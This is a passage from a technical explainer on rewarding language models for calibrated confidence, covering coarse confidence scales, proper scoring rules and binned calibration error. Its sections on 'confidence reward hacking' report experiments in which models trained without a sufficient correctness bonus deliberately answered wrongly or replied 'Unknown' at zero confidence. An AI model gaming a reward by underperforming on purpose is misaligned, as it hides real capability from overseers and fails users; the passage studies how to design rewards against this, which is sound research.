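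Under the log score, the errors are in the opposite direction. Stating 0 or 1 is optimal only when the outcome is certain, so the model effectively chooses among 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It states 0.75 for every success probability above about 0.63. These answers are right 81.5% of the time, so the model is 6.5 points underconfident at 0.75 and, by symmetry, 6.5 points overconfident at 0.25. The ECE is 0.048, three times as high as under the Brier score.

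Calibration at the middle values depends little on the assumption that success probabilities are evenly spread. If easier questions are more common, so that the density of success probabilities rises in proportion to p, the Brier-trained model is off by 2.1 percentage points at 0.25, 1.0 at 0.5 and 0.7 at 0.75. The errors are larger at the two ends, 8.3 points at 0 and 6.1 at 1.

A calibrated policy can even earn less reward than a miscalibrated one. Suppose the allowed values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the success probability is again spread evenly. The model would be calibrated at all three values if it stated 0.2 for success probabilities below 0.4, 0.5 for those between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 for those above 0.6. But for an answer with a success probability of 0.38, stating 0.5 earns more under the Brier score than stating 0.2, because 0.5 is closer. The best policy therefore switches values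 at 0.35 and 0.65. It is miscalibrated by 2.5 percentage points at 0.2 and 0.8, but its average Brier score is 0.0015 better than the calibrated policy's.

### The cost in Brier score

Stating c when the success probability is p adds (c − p)² to the expected Brier score. Averaged over a reporting range in which p has mean p̄, the added loss is

average of (c − p)² = variance of p within the range + (c − p̄)².

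The variance is the loss added by giving one number to answers with different success probabilities, and it would remain even if the value were perfectly placed. The second term is the squared calibration error at c, and a better-placed value would remove it. In the example with three allowed values, all of the Brier-trained model's added loss of 0.023 comes from misplacement, because each reporting range contains only one success probability.

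If the allowed values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with spacing d, and p is spread evenly, the added loss is d²/12 everywhere on the scale. A middle value has a range of width d, where the variance is d²/12 and there is no misplacement. An end value has a range of width d/2, where the variance of d²/48 and the squared misplacement of d²/16 also add up to d²/12. With eleven values, the added loss is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008.

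A model that could state p exactly would have an average Brier score of 0.167 on these questions. The table shows how much worse the score gets on two kinds of scale. One has evenly spaced values including 0 and 1, and the other places each value at the middle of one of K equal ranges:

| Number of values (K) | Evenly spaced, including 0 and 1 | Middles of equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
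| 3 | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If only two or three confidence values are allowed, their placement matters a great deal. Coarseness does little harm with about ten values, wherever they are placed, as long as p is spread over the whole scale.

These figures also assume that the model can estimate p exactly. A forecaster whose finer distinctions are partly noise loses less from rounding, and may even gain. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out the effect for weather services, which often simplify their probabilities before issuing them. If a service replaces every forecast in a bin with the bin's average forecast, the Brier score rises by

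2 × (covariance of forecast and outcome within the bin) − (variance of the forecasts within the bin).

For a forecaster who states p exactly, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula gives the variance term from above. If the outcomes in a bin rise less than half as fast as the forecasts, the formula gives a negative value and rounding improves the score. Stephenson and colleagues found the opposite effect in 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. Sorting these forecasts into a small number of bins made the Brier score up to 25% worse.

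### Success probabilities crowded near 1

Ten values are too few when most of the success probabilities fall between two of them. Suppose a strong model answers fairly easy questions, with p spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. On a scale of tenths, it states 0.9 when p is below 0.95 and 1 when p is above it, and in both cases it is off by 2.5 percentage points on average. The added loss is again 0.0008, the same as if the model stated 0.95 for every answer, so distinguishing riskier answers from safer ones does not improve its Brier score. Replacing 0.9 and 1 with 0.925 and 0.975 would cut the added loss to a quarter.

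This may matter to a user even though 0.0008 is small in absolute terms on the Brier score. A stated confidence of 1 covers both an answer with p = 0.96 and one with p = 0.999, although the first is forty times as likely to be wrong. If a program chains ten independent steps, all stated at 1, the chain succeeds 66% of the time when each step has p = 0.96 and 99% of the time when each has p = 0.999.

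A model that states high confidence is not necessarily in this position. Wang and colleagues report that the few high values reasoning models favour appear on both right and wrong answers, so a model's actual chances of success may vary much more than its stated confidence.

### Where to put the values

Pulse-code modulation, which transmits speech as numbers, faces the same problem because it measures a voltage many times a second and sends the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, showed that for any finite number of levels, the best set must meet two conditions. Each boundary between two levels must lie halfway between them, and each level must be the average of the signals it stands for. For confidence values under the Brier score, a reward-maximizing model meets the first condition automatically. The second is the calibration condition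 from the start of this section, so the best-placed values are also calibrated.

Levels should be closer together where the signal is more likely to fall. Lloyd cites an earlier result by Panter and Dite that, when there are very many levels, their density should be proportional to the cube root of the signal's probability density. If success probabilities near 0.95 are eight times as common as those near 0.5, the allowed values near 0.95 should be about half as far apart as those near 0.5.

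The averaging condition holds for every strictly proper reward. For any stated confidence, the expected reward is linear in the success probability p, so a group of answers whose success probabilities average 0.7 has the same expected reward per answer as a single answer with p = 0.7. Under a strictly proper reward, 0.7 is the best confidence to state for that single answer, so it is also the best for the group.

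*Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) proves a more general version. A Bregman divergence is a measure of distance built from a curve that bends upward. The distance from p to c is the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at c. For a strictly proper reward, the curve is the expected reward of an honest model (p² for RLCR), the tangent is the expected reward for always stating c, and the gap is the penalty for stating c when the truth is p. Under any Bregman divergence, the single best representative of a group is its average. Any other choice increases the mean distance from the group's members by exactly the distance from the average to that choice, so the split into spread and misplacement carries over from the Brier score to the log score. The paper also reports the converse, that among smooth measures only Bregman divergences have this property.

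The log-trained model in the three-value example loses 0.106 more per answer than it would by stating 0.6 and 0.8. Of this, 0.024 comes from spread and 0.082 from misplacement, the extra loss from stating 0.5 for a group that averages 0.7.

The best set of values still depends on the score, because the boundaries between values do. When p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three values are allowed, the best set is 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 under the Brier score and about 0.155, 0.5 and 0.845 under the log score. The two sets differ more when many success probabilities lie near 0 or 1, where the log score penalizes an error of a given size much more heavily. A developer who knows which decisions the confidence will inform can also choose the values to suit those decisions. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008) does this for a decision-maker who can work with only a few prior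 probabilities, and it measures the loss by how much worse the resulting decisions are on average.

### Relabelling and retraining

A developer seldom knows the distribution of p before training, but can measure accuracy at each stated value afterwards and show users that accuracy instead. If answers stated at 0.99 are right 80% of the time, the interface shows "80%". The model's behaviour does not change, so the reporting ranges stay the same and each label now equals the average p in its range. In the example with three values, relabelling 0.5 as 0.6 and 0.99 as 0.8 removes all of the Brier-trained model's added loss. For the log-trained model, relabelling 0.5 as 0.7 restores calibration and removes about three quarters of the added loss, but the two kinds of question still share one label.

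Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) use a form of this method in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*. They sort answers by stated confidence, divide them into bins of about equal size, and use the share of right answers in each bin as the new confidence. They also show that the new confidence can be right on average but wrong for some kinds of question. In their example, four answers with a confidence of 0.8 have success probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, but a user who asks only the first two questions gets right answers 65% of the time, and one who asks only the last two gets them 95% of the time. Manggala and colleagues therefore group similar questions and fit separate labels for each group, which improved calibration within groups by around 10% to 40%. A change in the mix of questions causes the same problem, since it moves the average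 within each confidence range.

Putting the corrected numbers into the reward and training again moves the switch points, so the corrected numbers are no longer correct. Suppose that p is spread evenly and the allowed values under the Brier score are 0, 0.5 and 1. The switch points are 0.25 and 0.75, and the average p in the three ranges is 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. The model is calibrated if the developer uses these averages as labels without retraining. If the developer instead retrains with them in the reward, the switch points move to 0.3125 and 0.6875. Answers stated at 0.125 are now right 15.6% of the time, an error of 3.1 points. Another round of correction and retraining reduces the error to 0.8 points, and with further rounds the values approach 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

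Relabelling alone cuts the added loss from 0.0208 to 0.0130, and repeated retraining brings it close to 0.0093, the lowest possible with three values. Whenever the developer stops, one last relabelling without retraining restores calibration.

This back-and-forth has the same two steps as the clustering algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues, which assigns each point to its nearest representative, moves each representative to the average of its points, and repeats. They prove that the loss never rises and that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps on a finite set of points, but it may stop at a solution that is only locally best. The log-trained model reaches such a solution when relabelling makes its allowed values 0.01, 0.7 and 0.99. Retraining then changes nothing, because 0.7 is still the best statement for both kinds of question. The values 0.6 and 0.8 would represent the questions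 perfectly, but the model never uses 0.01 or 0.99, so it produces no data that would move them.

### What "high" means

Using words instead of numbers for confidence hides the miscalibration but doesn't remove its cause. The reward still attaches a number to "high", and that number determines the range of probabilities the model reports as "high", and therefore how often those answers are right.

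Suppose p is spread evenly across questions and a model can only label its answers "unsure", which counts as 0.5, or "high". If "high" counts as 0.75 under the Brier score, the model uses it whenever p is above 0.625, and 81% of these answers are right. If "high" counts as 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.745 and 87% are right. Under the log score with the same value of 0.99, the threshold is 0.851 and 93% are right. Users see the same word in all three cases. A developer can tell them what it means by publishing the measured accuracy of "high" answers, which may be far from the number used in the reward.

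People have misread probability words with serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he thought this meant the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much information such wording loses.

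### Rounded human forecasts

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

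Friedman and colleagues chose the bins to match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. An analyst who writes "we judge" conveys little more than that something is likely, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. The official vocabulary, from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven steps. They tested it both with equal bins and with the uneven bins of the current guidelines, where the two end bins are narrow. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average across questions, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are each year's top 2% of performers.

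| Bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 equal | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 equal | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 equal | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 7 uneven | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero (the median was 0.032), so a small absolute loss is a large relative one. For forecasters as a whole, the average losses with equal bins are about twice those calculated above for an even spread of p (12.5%, 5.6% and 1.0%). The actual forecasts were far from evenly spread, with 19% at exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding those to the middle of a wide end bin moves them a long way. The uneven scale, which has the same number of steps but narrower bins where forecasts are most common, reduced the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%.

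With rounding to seven equal bins, the superforecasters' average loss was 1.8% for forecasts near 50% and 85.8% for those in the two end bins. Among all forecasters, rounding the end-bin forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%, because many people had been overconfident and rounding made their forecasts less extreme.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins the forecasters could use. For each question, they found the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This number averaged 6.1 and was above seven for 42% of the questions. For individual superforecasters, the average was 11.3. People with an hour of probability training or who worked in teams could use more bins, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

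The results held up when Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to the average in each bin instead of its midpoint, so misplaced midpoints do not explain them. Participants gave percentages, about three quarters of them multiples of five, and the researchers did the rounding. The study therefore measures the information a coarse scale discards, but not how people would behave if they had to use one. Friedman and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a forecast made with "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%, and nobody can score it without knowing which.

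## Floors, ceilings and the incentive to answer correctly

When a single reward covers both accuracy and calibration, the confidence value a model states also affects how much it gains by being right. A model can often raise its success probability p by reasoning for longer or choosing a different answer, and can always lower it by giving up. If f(c) is the reward for a right answer stated at confidence c and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one, the expected reward is g(c) + p[f(c) − g(c)]. Raising p by 0.1 while still stating c therefore adds 0.1 × [f(c) − g(c)].

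Under the plain correctness reward, this gain is 1 at every confidence. Under RLCR it is

[1 − (1 − c)²] − [−c²] = 2c.

A right answer earns 1.8 more than a wrong one when the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 more when it states 0.1. At a stated confidence of 0, both earn 0, so the model gains nothing by answering correctly.

This does little harm if the model can state any probability, because its best confidence rises as soon as p rises above 0. On a coarse scale, 0 can remain the best value for much longer. The table shows the highest expected RLCR reward with and without a restriction to 0, 0.5 and 1:

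| Success probability | Any value allowed | Only 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three values, raising p from 0 to 0.25 does not increase the reward. A model that solves one in ten problems of some type gets no extra reward for learning to solve two in ten, even though it has the most to learn from hard problems. The range of p with no added reward ends at 0.05 on a scale of tenths and at 0.005 with whole percentages. Dropping 0 from the scale removes this range. If the lowest allowed value is 0.1, any increase in p raises the reward by at least 0.2 times that increase.

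### What RLCR guarantees

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR gives the highest expected reward when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's probability of being right as its confidence. The proof assumes that the model can state this probability exactly for every answer it considers. Suppose instead that the model can state only 0, 0.5 or 1, and is choosing between an answer with a 5% chance of being right and one with a 20% chance. The best confidence to state for either answer is 0, which earns a reward of 0. RLCR therefore no longer favors the answer more likely to be right, although it doesn't favor the other one either.

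The guarantee also depends on the size of the correctness bonus. Suppose a model has probability p of answering correctly and reports confidence c. If its reward is a bonus λ for a right answer minus a calibration loss, each unit increase in p changes the expected reward by λ minus the amount by which the loss for a right answer exceeds the loss for a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference in losses is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c. It never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to ensure that a higher p never lowers the expected reward. For the log score, the difference is ln[(1 − c)/c], which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough if c can take any value between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues therefore extend their result only to bounded scoring rules.

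The paper's experiments are consistent with the guarantee. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both HotpotQA and mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math dataset, the RLCR model got 72.7% right on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.9% for a model trained for correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only model, and its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.47. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, matched RLCR's ECE in mathematics and had a higher AUROC (0.78), but it requires running a second large model.

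Damani and colleagues also trained a model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it with RLCR. Its AUROC in mathematics rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on five unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. They suspect that the imitation step made the model forget other skills, in which case the reward did not cause the lower accuracy.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

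Without a correctness bonus, a model can maximize its reward under the Brier score by getting every answer wrong. A model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative unless the outcome is certain. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest reward available. Tan and colleagues use the term confidence reward hacking for a model that answers wrongly or abstains on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate.

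Adding a bonus of 1 for a right answer fixes the Brier score, but not the log score. The reward for correctness plus log score is f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), and the gain from a higher success probability is

f(c) − g(c) = 1 + ln[c/(1 − c)].

This is negative for c below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. An honest model's expected reward starts at 0 when p = 0, falls to −0.31 at p = 0.27, and returns to 0 at about p = 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 always earns 0, so it has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. For example, a model with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19 if it tries its best and states 0.5. It does better by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

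Between 0.27 and 0.65, getting slightly better at answering the question raises the reward, but giving up completely raises it more. Whether the model learns to give up may depend on whether it ever tries doing so during training.

A model can also give deliberately wrong answers in only some of its attempts. If it has a 20% chance of being right when it tries, and it tries half the time, its success probability p is 10%, and 0.1 is an honest confidence. The model can therefore lower p to any level below its best. Tan and colleagues point out that if the reward for honest reporting falls anywhere as p rises, the model can exploit this by lowering p.

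### A floor can remove the incentive

If the lowest confidence the model may state is 0.3, the gain there is 1 + ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.15. The gain is larger at every higher confidence, so raising p always increases the expected score. A deliberate error now scores at most ln 0.7 = −0.36, because the model must state a confidence of at least 0.3. The model with an even chance does better by trying, which gives an expected score of −0.19.

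The restriction makes calibration worse. When p is 0.02, the lowest confidence the model can state is still 0.3, which is 28 percentage points too high. A developer can relabel the lowest value with its measured accuracy after training. Alternatively, the developer can apply the floor in the reward formula instead of the prompt, so that the model may write any number but the formula treats everything below 0.3 as 0.3. This second approach removes the incentive for deliberate errors without forcing the model to overstate its confidence, but it gives the model no reason to distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% chance.

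Reducing the weight of the log score allows a much lower floor. With weight k, the gain from a correct answer turns negative when confidence is below 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). Tan and colleagues chose k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which puts the threshold at 1/203. The lowest confidence value in their experiments counted as 1/202, just above the threshold. If confidence could take any value from 0 to 1, the same reward would encourage deliberate errors.

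### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues require three things of a reward:

- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong one falls.
- Stating the success probability gives the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest model rises with its success probability.

The first condition turns out to follow from the second. To check the third, take the slope of an honest model's expected reward, c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c):

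f(c) − g(c) + [c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c)].

The term in square brackets is zero for any proper reward, because the expected reward has zero slope at the honest statement. This leaves the gain f(c) − g(c), which never falls as c rises and is therefore smallest at the bottom of the scale.

Their characterization theorem follows from this. In its weak form, which allows ties, a reward with smooth f and g meets the conditions from some confidence a upward if and only if it satisfies two requirements. First, the reward must be proper, with a nonnegative weight m(c) on abstention bets. Second, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one just above a. If m(c) is positive everywhere, the conditions hold strictly. On the full scale, the second requirement means that the fixed amount added to the bets must be at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one.

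For a finite set of allowed values, a designer can therefore check only the lowest value. If that value is 0, RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both score 0 (f(0) = g(0) = 0). The Brier score without a bonus fails at 0, where a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

A designer may also want the model to give up when its chances are poor. Tan and colleagues show how to do this by subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. An honest model's expected reward then falls until p reaches t and rises afterwards. In RLCR, that expected reward becomes (p − t)². But a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 earns t², so giving up earns more than an honest attempt until p reaches 2t, twice the intended threshold. With t = 0.2, an honest answer with p = 0.3 earns 0.01 and a deliberate error earns 0.04. If the lowest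 allowed confidence is also 0.2, a deliberate error earns 0, and an honest attempt earns more for every p above 0.2.

### Which rewards led to deliberate errors

Tan and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 100. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, easy questions come with both relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither, so that the model has to rely on memory. The table gives accuracy in percent after training, next to the gain f(c) − g(c) at a stated confidence of 0.1:

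| Reward | Gain at 0.1 | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 39.4 |
| Brier score only | −0.80 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score only | −2.20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log score | −1.20 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + double Brier score | −0.60 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
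| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 0.59 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 40.6 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 38.0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 62.3 | 20.5 | 31.7 | 38.9 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 22.6 |

Rewards without a correctness bonus drove accuracy to zero. When the bonus was too small, the model sometimes gave up on only some questions. On modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier score reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Late in training, the model gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might miss the model giving up on hard questions, especially if it was improving on easier ones at the same time.

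The theory shows when deliberate errors earn more reward than trying to answer correctly, but it does not predict when they will appear. Under the doubled Brier score, they earn more when p is below 0.5. The model got only about a third of the hard BigMath questions right, yet it kept trying. On DeepMath it stopped trying even on the easy questions, although a model trained for correctness got 53% of those right. Once a model states 0 confidence for everything, it is hard to recover, because under this reward a right answer stated at 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking arises to future work.

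On ordinary HotpotQA, neither of the two rewards with too small a bonus clearly reduced accuracy. It was 64.7% with the log score and 65.1% with the doubled Brier score, compared with 65.7% when only correctness was rewarded. These accuracies are close to the point where answering honestly becomes the better strategy under the log score.

Models trained with rewards that met the conditions mostly kept their accuracy. The main exception was the Brier-log hybrid, which reached only 22.6% accuracy on medium DeepMath questions, compared with 39.4% for training on correctness alone. Meeting the conditions ensures that answering correctly more often raises the expected reward, but the increase can be small. At a stated confidence of 0.4, the hybrid gives a correct answer 0.51 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 0.80 for RLCR and 1 for correctness alone. This smaller difference may explain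 part of the hybrid's lower accuracy, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues also ordered the safe rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence. From least to most, the order is correctness alone, the Overconfidence rewards, RLCR, the Underconfidence rewards and the Brier-log hybrid. The researchers measured each trained model's bias as its accuracy minus its average confidence.

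The biases mostly followed this order across datasets and three models. On BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone was the most overconfident, and the one trained with Overconfidence-1000 was slightly less so. RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the required answer format.

An ideal model would be honest under any of the strictly proper rewards on this spectrum, and a scale with 101 values is too fine for shifted switch points to explain the biases. They must come from imperfect learning, where the relative price of different mistakes matters. For an answer with p = 0.5, the expected penalties are:

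| Reward | Stating 0.3 | Stating 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Overconfidence-1000 penalizes both mistakes far less than RLCR does. The model trained with it may have stayed overconfident because the calibration incentive was weak, not only because it was lopsided. Tan and colleagues scaled the rewards so that a right answer stated with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer stated with confidence near 0 earns 0. This keeps the overall range of rewards comparable, but not the strength of the calibration term.

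### Clipping the log score

The log score needs limits near 0 and 1 for a more basic reason, since a training algorithm cannot average an infinite penalty with other rewards. With the cut-off of 0.001 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues use, the worst score is ln 0.001 = −6.9, and they then rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1. (The formula in their appendix would still allow the logarithm of zero for a wrong answer, but their main text describes the clipping correctly.)

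Confidence values within a clipped zone all receive the same score, so the model cannot learn to distinguish them. The 0-to-10 scale avoids this problem because each zone contains only one allowed value. On this scale, the cut-off determines when the model should use the end values. With a cut-off of 0.01, stating 10 gives a higher expected score than stating 9 when p is above 0.960. The threshold rises to 0.978 with a cut-off of 0.001 and to 0.991 with one in a million. A smaller cut-off therefore makes a stated 10 rarer and more reliable, but it also leads the model to state 9 for more of its nearly certain answers.

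Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a reward with no correctness bonus. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the log score alone destroyed accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by training only the confidence and treating the answer as part of the input, so a deliberately wrong answer never earns credit. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, did not fall, and on four other models it changed by less than two percentage points.

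The method also worked on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several right answers, where the model rates each answer separately. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69. The gains from training on TriviaQA partly transferred to other kinds of questions. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, ECE stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

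After training, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. The restricted scale cannot account for the larger errors, because with these eleven values and this clipping, a model that always chose the best value would be off by at most 8 percentage points at any of them. The two Qwen models had therefore not learned the best policy.

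### A floor at chance level and a cap at 0.99

On a multiple-choice question with k options, blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/k, so 1/k is a natural floor for stated confidence. *REHEARSE*, by Fang, Zhao and colleagues, uses this floor with a cap of 0.99. The model plays 50 rounds of a game in which it answers four-option questions, states a confidence and receives its score. Instead of training the model, the method then adds a record of the game to the prompt for new questions.

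For a question with k options answered at confidence c, the score is log₂(kc) if the answer is right and log₂[k(1 − c)/(k − 1)] if it is wrong, multiplied by 30 for display. Both scores are zero at c = 1/k. With four options, an answer at 90% confidence gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong, while one at 99% gains 60 or loses 187.

Apart from its units and a constant, this rule is again correctness plus log score, with a correctness bonus of ln 3 (about 1.10) instead of 1. Below a success probability p of 0.25, raising p would lower the expected score, and the floor lies at exactly 0.25. If a developer used this rule as a training reward, a deliberate error would earn at most 0, and any answer more likely to be correct than a random guess, meaning p above 0.25, would earn more. For p below 0.25, the model would have to overstate its confidence.

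Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on three benchmarks. Average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step, which alone lowered ECE to 0.17 and raised accuracy to 78%.

The exact scoring rule mattered little. Fang and colleagues compared it with a rule that adds c − 1/k for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, and the average difference in ECE between the two was only 0.011. The second rule is not strictly proper, although they describe it that way. Its expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k), so the best stated confidence is the cap whenever p is above 0.5 and the floor whenever p is below. The models were only shown their scores, not trained to maximize them, so this result is weak evidence of how the two rules would compare in training.

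### What a cap costs

A cap on confidence never gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the model can still report the lowest values. It does weaken the incentive to improve once the success probability exceeds the cap. Under RLCR with a cap of 0.7, the expected reward gained per unit of success probability levels off at 1.4 instead of rising to 2.

The cap harms calibration more, because the model understates its confidence in every answer whose success probability p is above the cap. If p is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 and the cap is 0.9, the model states 0.9 and is right 95% of the time. With a cap of 0.99, the understatement is at most one percentage point. It may be even smaller in training if the checker makes mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, an answer that is certain to be right has only a 99% chance of being rewarded as right.

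Raising the cap makes the penalty for rare errors much larger. In Fang and colleagues' game, a cap of 0.999 would increase the largest loss from 187 to 287 points and add less than half a point to the largest win. Stating 0.999 instead of 0.99 would raise the expected score only if p were above 0.996, and a model would have to give hundreds of answers at that level before its results showed whether the higher value was justified.

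## Binned calibration error as a measurement and as a reward

Allowed confidence values and bins both divide the range from 0 to 1. Allowed values restrict what the model can write, so they affect which statement earns the most reward. An evaluator chooses the bins afterwards to compute expected calibration error (ECE), without changing the model's statements. But if someone uses the measured error to train a model or to choose between models, the bins also affect which statements are favored.

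For N answers sorted into bins B₁, B₂ and so on,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a bin, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average stated confidence. The bin sizes cancel, which leaves

ECE = (1/N) Σₘ |Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)|,

with the inner sum running over the answers in bin m. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, before the formula takes the absolute value. Errors in different bins always add up.

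### Cancellation and chance

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 on 100 answers and gets 95 of them right, and states 0.95 on another 100 and gets 90 right. Both values are off by five percentage points, and the higher confidence has the lower accuracy. If one bin covers both values, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.925, so the ECE is zero, whereas separate bins give an ECE of 0.05.

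Narrower bins reveal such errors, but they also cause more chance variation to be counted as miscalibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the share of correct answers in a bin differs a little from their average success probability, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of canceling. For example, if such a model gives 1,000 answers with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, its expected ECE is about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that this chance error grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. A reported ECE of 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many bins and answers were used.

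Researchers have known about these faults for years. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) credits Nixon and colleagues (2019) with showing that the measured calibration error depends on the binning scheme. It also cites Kumar and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that binned metrics can severely underestimate calibration error. According to Lu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues started from correction methods whose predictions seemed well calibrated but looked worse with more bins. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that changing the number of bins could reverse conclusions about which image classifiers were better calibrated.

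Jiang and colleagues avoid bins by estimating the right probability for each item separately. One of their datasets has 100 human labels for each pair of sentences, which show how likely people are to judge that the second sentence follows from the first. Because so many labels are expensive, they propose asking two or three people for a numerical estimate instead. This works when the uncertainty lies in human judgment. For a question with one right answer, a developer can sample many answers from the model and count how many are right, but this gives the model's success rate on the question, not the probability that a particular answer is right.

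### When the stated values are already discrete

If a model uses only a few values, the evaluator can treat each one as its own group. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, define ECE this way, as the average gap between each reported value and the share of positive outcomes at that value. A scale of tenths gives eleven groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose bin edges, and errors at different values can't cancel each other out.

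The same formula fails when the model can state any number. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the predictor reports them exactly. No two reports coincide, so every group contains a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and so the measured ECE is at least 1/3 however large the sample. Manggala and colleagues make their correction methods output a finite set of values partly because the calibration of a continuous output is hard to assess.

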